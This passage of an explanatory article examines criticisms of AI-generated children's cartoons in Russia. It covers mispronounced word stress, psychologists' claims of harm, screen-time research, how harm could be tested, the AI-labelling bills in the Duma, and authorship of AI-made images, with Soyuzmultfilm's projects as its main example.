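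Word stress is difficult for Russian speech generators because ordinary Russian text doesn't mark it, and moving it can change a word's meaning. *Замок* means "castle" when stressed on the first syllable and "lock" when stressed on the second. A fairy tale may well include both words, and a program has to tell them apart from context.

Children learn words by hearing them, so a cartoon that repeatedly mispronounces a word could plausibly teach them the mistake. But they also hear words from parents and teachers, who mostly pronounce them correctly. REN TV's report of Bogoroditskaya's remarks has no figures on how often AI series get the stress wrong or how many children copy the mistakes.

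She also warned that illiterate visuals are especially dangerous for children with dyslexia or dysgraphia, disorders of reading and writing. She may have meant misspelled words on screen, since image models sometimes add nonsense lettering. A child who already struggles to connect letters with sounds could find this confusing. This risk of confusion is a good reason to check every sign and title in a cartoon, but it isn't evidence that AI series cause reading problems.

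In its summary line, Izvestia doesn't attribute the other two objections, lack of emotion and primitive plots, to anyone. Both are partly matters of taste. The article's tags include the composers Schnittke, Beethoven and Bach. If they are the standard for the music, a lot of hand-made children's television would also fall short.

Bogoroditskaya did say in Izvestia's *Педагог объяснила опасность ИИ-сериалов для детей* (2026) that AI series could give children another way to evaluate a good literary work and process what they have taken in. For example, a child who has read the book could argue about whether the heroine on screen behaves as she should. This benefit is relevant to Soyuzmultfilm's project, which adapts Yulia Ivanova's books.

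### Clips that nobody checks

In RIA Novosti's *Психолог рассказала о вреде ИИ-мультфильмов* (2026), child and family psychologist Nadezhda Rezenova criticized a different kind of cartoon, the short AI-generated videos with fruit and berry heroes that have spread widely on social media. She said people watch them to relax because they have no real meaning, but get no rest because the brain is still processing information. She added that a child who watches meaningless videos is wasting time.

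Her argument about rest applies equally to every cartoon. The brain also processes information during *Hedgehog in the Fog*, so this can't be what makes the fruit clips worse. Her point about wasted time is more convincing, but it holds only if the clips have no worthwhile content.

In Life.ru's *«Ребёнок не успевает сосредоточиться»* (2026), another psychologist, Galina Reintal, warns that regularly watching short, intense AI cartoons may make it harder for a child to stay with one activity for long. If she is right, the cause is the length and pace of the clips, so a frantic hand-drawn clip would have the same effect. AI matters because it makes such clips very cheap to produce.

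In December 2025, the cybercrime department of Russia's Interior Ministry said that the number of AI videos for children was growing, and that many had no educational value and served mainly to hold a child's attention and show advertising. About 60% of parents let children under two watch videos on hosting sites, and a third do so daily, according to the ministry's figures in www1.ru's *AI videos for children flood the Internet* (2025). The article also mentions "digital dementia", a popular phrase and not a medical diagnosis.

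The problem also exists outside Russia. Sullivan (2026) begins *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* with a video of two cartoon children singing about riding in a car, which was played almost 50,000 times in five months. After her investigation, YouTube closed six channels for breaking its terms of service and one for breaking its spam policy.

A hypothetical example shows why people make such videos. If advertisers pay a dollar per thousand views, a video with 50,000 views earns $50. That wouldn't pay for a day of an animator's work, but someone who generates twenty of them a day with AI could earn $1,000 from each day's output. The maker gains almost nothing by spending an extra hour on corrections, so the mistakes stay in.

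By contrast, a studio that wants to sell toys and make sequels needs children to remember a character and parents to trust the name. Engelbrecht makes a similar distinction between users of AI in *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*. She has made children's media for 25 years, including for Sesame Street and Netflix, and calls AI "just a tool" that is magic in the right hands. Her five kinds of slop, or careless AI material, include videos that are "confidently wrong" and others that resemble a fever dream.

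### Which objections apply to a studio production?

Misplaced word stress is the easiest fault for a studio to fix. Somebody only has to listen to the finished episode once and correct the bad lines, which is quick enough even for a short schedule. Actors rarely make such mistakes, and a director who hears one can ask for another take. Soyuzmultfilm included voice work in its AI tests in 2025, so the objection could apply to it.

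A composer can still write the music, as one did for "Don Ku-Ku", and Soyuzmultfilm's managers didn't list music among their uses of AI. If the studio generated the score with AI to save time, critics could fairly ask whether it was any good.

Lack of emotion is harder to fix because it concerns the acting. Ryabov pointed out that trailers suit AI partly because they have no complex emotional scenes, but a book adaptation will probably have several. Animators can rough out those scenes first, though this would use up some of the time AI saved.

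Cheap hand-made series also lack emotion, with stiff faces and repeated gestures, but children often like them. The fair comparison for a four-month AI cartoon is with what the same studio could have made by hand for the same money.

Primitive plots should be less of a problem in an adaptation, since the original writer has already worked out the story. But if Soyuzmultfilm wrote its script during the four-month production, it might have had as little time to rewrite as Sakhinov had on "Don Ku-Ku", and the plot could suffer even if people wrote every word. If the script was ready beforehand, this is much less of a worry, but the time saved is smaller than claimed because the four months don't include writing the script.

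Reintal's warning about attention applies more to the studio's short AI-made Cheburashka videos than to the adaptation. If the problem is a stream of very short, busy clips, good drawing and a famous hero won't fix it. The warning would not apply to a calm half-hour film made with the same tools.

### What would count as evidence of harm?

Izvestia's *Ученые усомнились во вреде гаджетов для детей* (2026) reports on a review of 30 studies of screen time in general and children's speech, social skills and sleep. The review found that the effect of screens depends on what children watch, their age and whether parents take part, as well as on the number of hours. Some programmes can help preschoolers recognise letters and learn social skills, while too much screen use can take time away from play, reading and conversation.

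The review makes a blanket judgement for or against AI cartoons look doubtful, although it was not about AI video. If content matters so much, a well-written AI series could be better for a child than a poor hand-drawn one. The review also suggests that parents can reduce the risk by watching too, whether people or AI drew the pictures.

In their reported remarks, neither Bogoroditskaya nor Rezenova cites a study of how AI-made cartoons affect learning or development. To show that AI itself does harm, researchers would need to compare cartoons that differ only in whether AI was used. For example, animators and an AI-assisted team could each make a version with the same script, voices and score, and researchers could randomly assign children to watch one. They could then test how well the children followed the story, what new words they had learned and how long they could stay with a quiet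 task. Comparing a fruit clip with a Soviet classic would reveal little about AI's effects because the two differ in almost every way.

Parents' attitudes need a separate test, because a parent may object to AI without noticing any fault in the cartoon. Researchers could show two groups of parents the same cartoon and tell only one group that AI helped make it. If that group were less willing to let their children watch, being told about the AI would alone explain the difference.

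### What do view counts tell us?

AI cartoons can attract viewers. The fruit clips went viral, and even the car song in Sullivan's article averaged more than 300 plays a day. But views are weak evidence that children enjoy a cartoon, and weaker evidence that it is good. A small child often watches whatever the site plays next, and one child may account for dozens of plays.

A studio would learn more by finding out whether children finish an episode, ask for the next one and remember the characters a month later. Ticket sales would be even better evidence, because parents have to decide the film is worth the money. KION could supply the first kind of figure for "Poncho Moncho", its AI-assisted children's series, and a comparison with its hand-made series for the same age would be especially useful.

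Viewers have had much less to judge in Soyuzmultfilm's case. People could only react to the announced idea of making a cartoon with AI in four months, so their reactions would be a poor guide to how much children will like the finished cartoon.

### Does an AI cartoon need a label in Russia?

Labelling is voluntary under the AI law that the Duma passed on 8 July 2026. Anyone who makes audio or visual material with a large foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) may add a warning. The user and the model's provider agree on what it looks like. Sites and apps with more than 500,000 users a day must give people a way to add the warning on their own pages, as RIA Novosti reports in *Госдума приняла закон о маркировке созданного ИИ контента* (2026). This option is due to become available on 1 March 2027, according to CNews's *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные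 нейросетями* (2026).

A month before passing the law, the Duma rejected a much stricter bill. Dmitry Gusev and two other deputies wanted a "Made by AI" mark on every generated video, picture and text. Gusev argued that 70% of people can't tell an AI video from a real one. Anton Gorelkin replied that the rule would be hard to carry out because its sponsors hadn't worked out at what stage to add the mark or who would be responsible for its accuracy. Sostav's *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026) reports both arguments.

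Gorelkin's objection fits animation well. The heroes of the Nizhny Novgorod plasticine film were sculpted by hand, so a plain "Made by AI" label would mislead parents almost as much as no label. Gusev's argument hardly applies to cartoons, since nobody mistakes them for news footage. A better reason to label them is that some parents want to choose whether their children watch cartoons made with AI.

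In August, politicians and lawyers made two new attempts to require labels:

- Four Communist deputies introduced a bill to make companies that offer access to large AI models label the output, according to RIA Novosti's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026).
- A working group of the presidential council on civil law drafted amendments that would make users label AI-generated images, audio and video. The state would set the format, but the group had not yet settled who would be liable for a missing label, CNews reported.

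The working group's version would affect Soyuzmultfilm more directly because the studio uses AI models. In mid-November, the council was still revising its proposed amendments to the Civil Code.

Soyuzmultfilm could add a label without waiting for a law. If Mashkovtsev is right that audiences don't think about how a film was made, the studio would lose few viewers. A short note in the credits listing the parts AI made would also answer many of the questions about the four-month claim.

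### Who owns pictures that a model made?

Russia's Civil Code defines an author as the person whose creative work produced something, so an AI model can't be one. A film's authors include its director, scriptwriter and composer. A cartoon written and directed by people should therefore have human authors even if a model finished every frame.

In RAPSI's *Нормы ГК РФ позволяют урегулировать права в медиапроектах с ИИ* (2026), Vitaly Kalyatin, a professor at a private-law research centre attached to the Russian presidency, argues that Russia's existing Civil Code is enough to settle rights in creative projects that use AI. This is one expert's view, and individual pictures are harder cases than whole films. An artist who draws a hero and uses a model only to colour her has clearly done creative work, but it is difficult to say what creative work someone has done by typing one line and accepting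 the first picture.

This matters a lot to a studio that sells toys. If a rival copied a character, Soyuzmultfilm would want to show who designed it and how. Its animators already use AI to generate character prototypes, so the studio would be wise to keep their sketches and record their changes, much as Moonbug requires its artists to do.

The council's current amendments instead cover the use of authors' works to train AI, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Для обучения нейросетей предложили ввести правила использования авторских произведений* (2026). By 18 November the council had dropped one-off payments to rights holders for such training from the draft, according to Kommersant's *Авторам не будут компенсировать обучение нейросетей задним числом* (2026). Soyuzmultfilm could gain from this because it wants cheap and capable AI models, or lose because those models may have been trained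 on its own cartoons.
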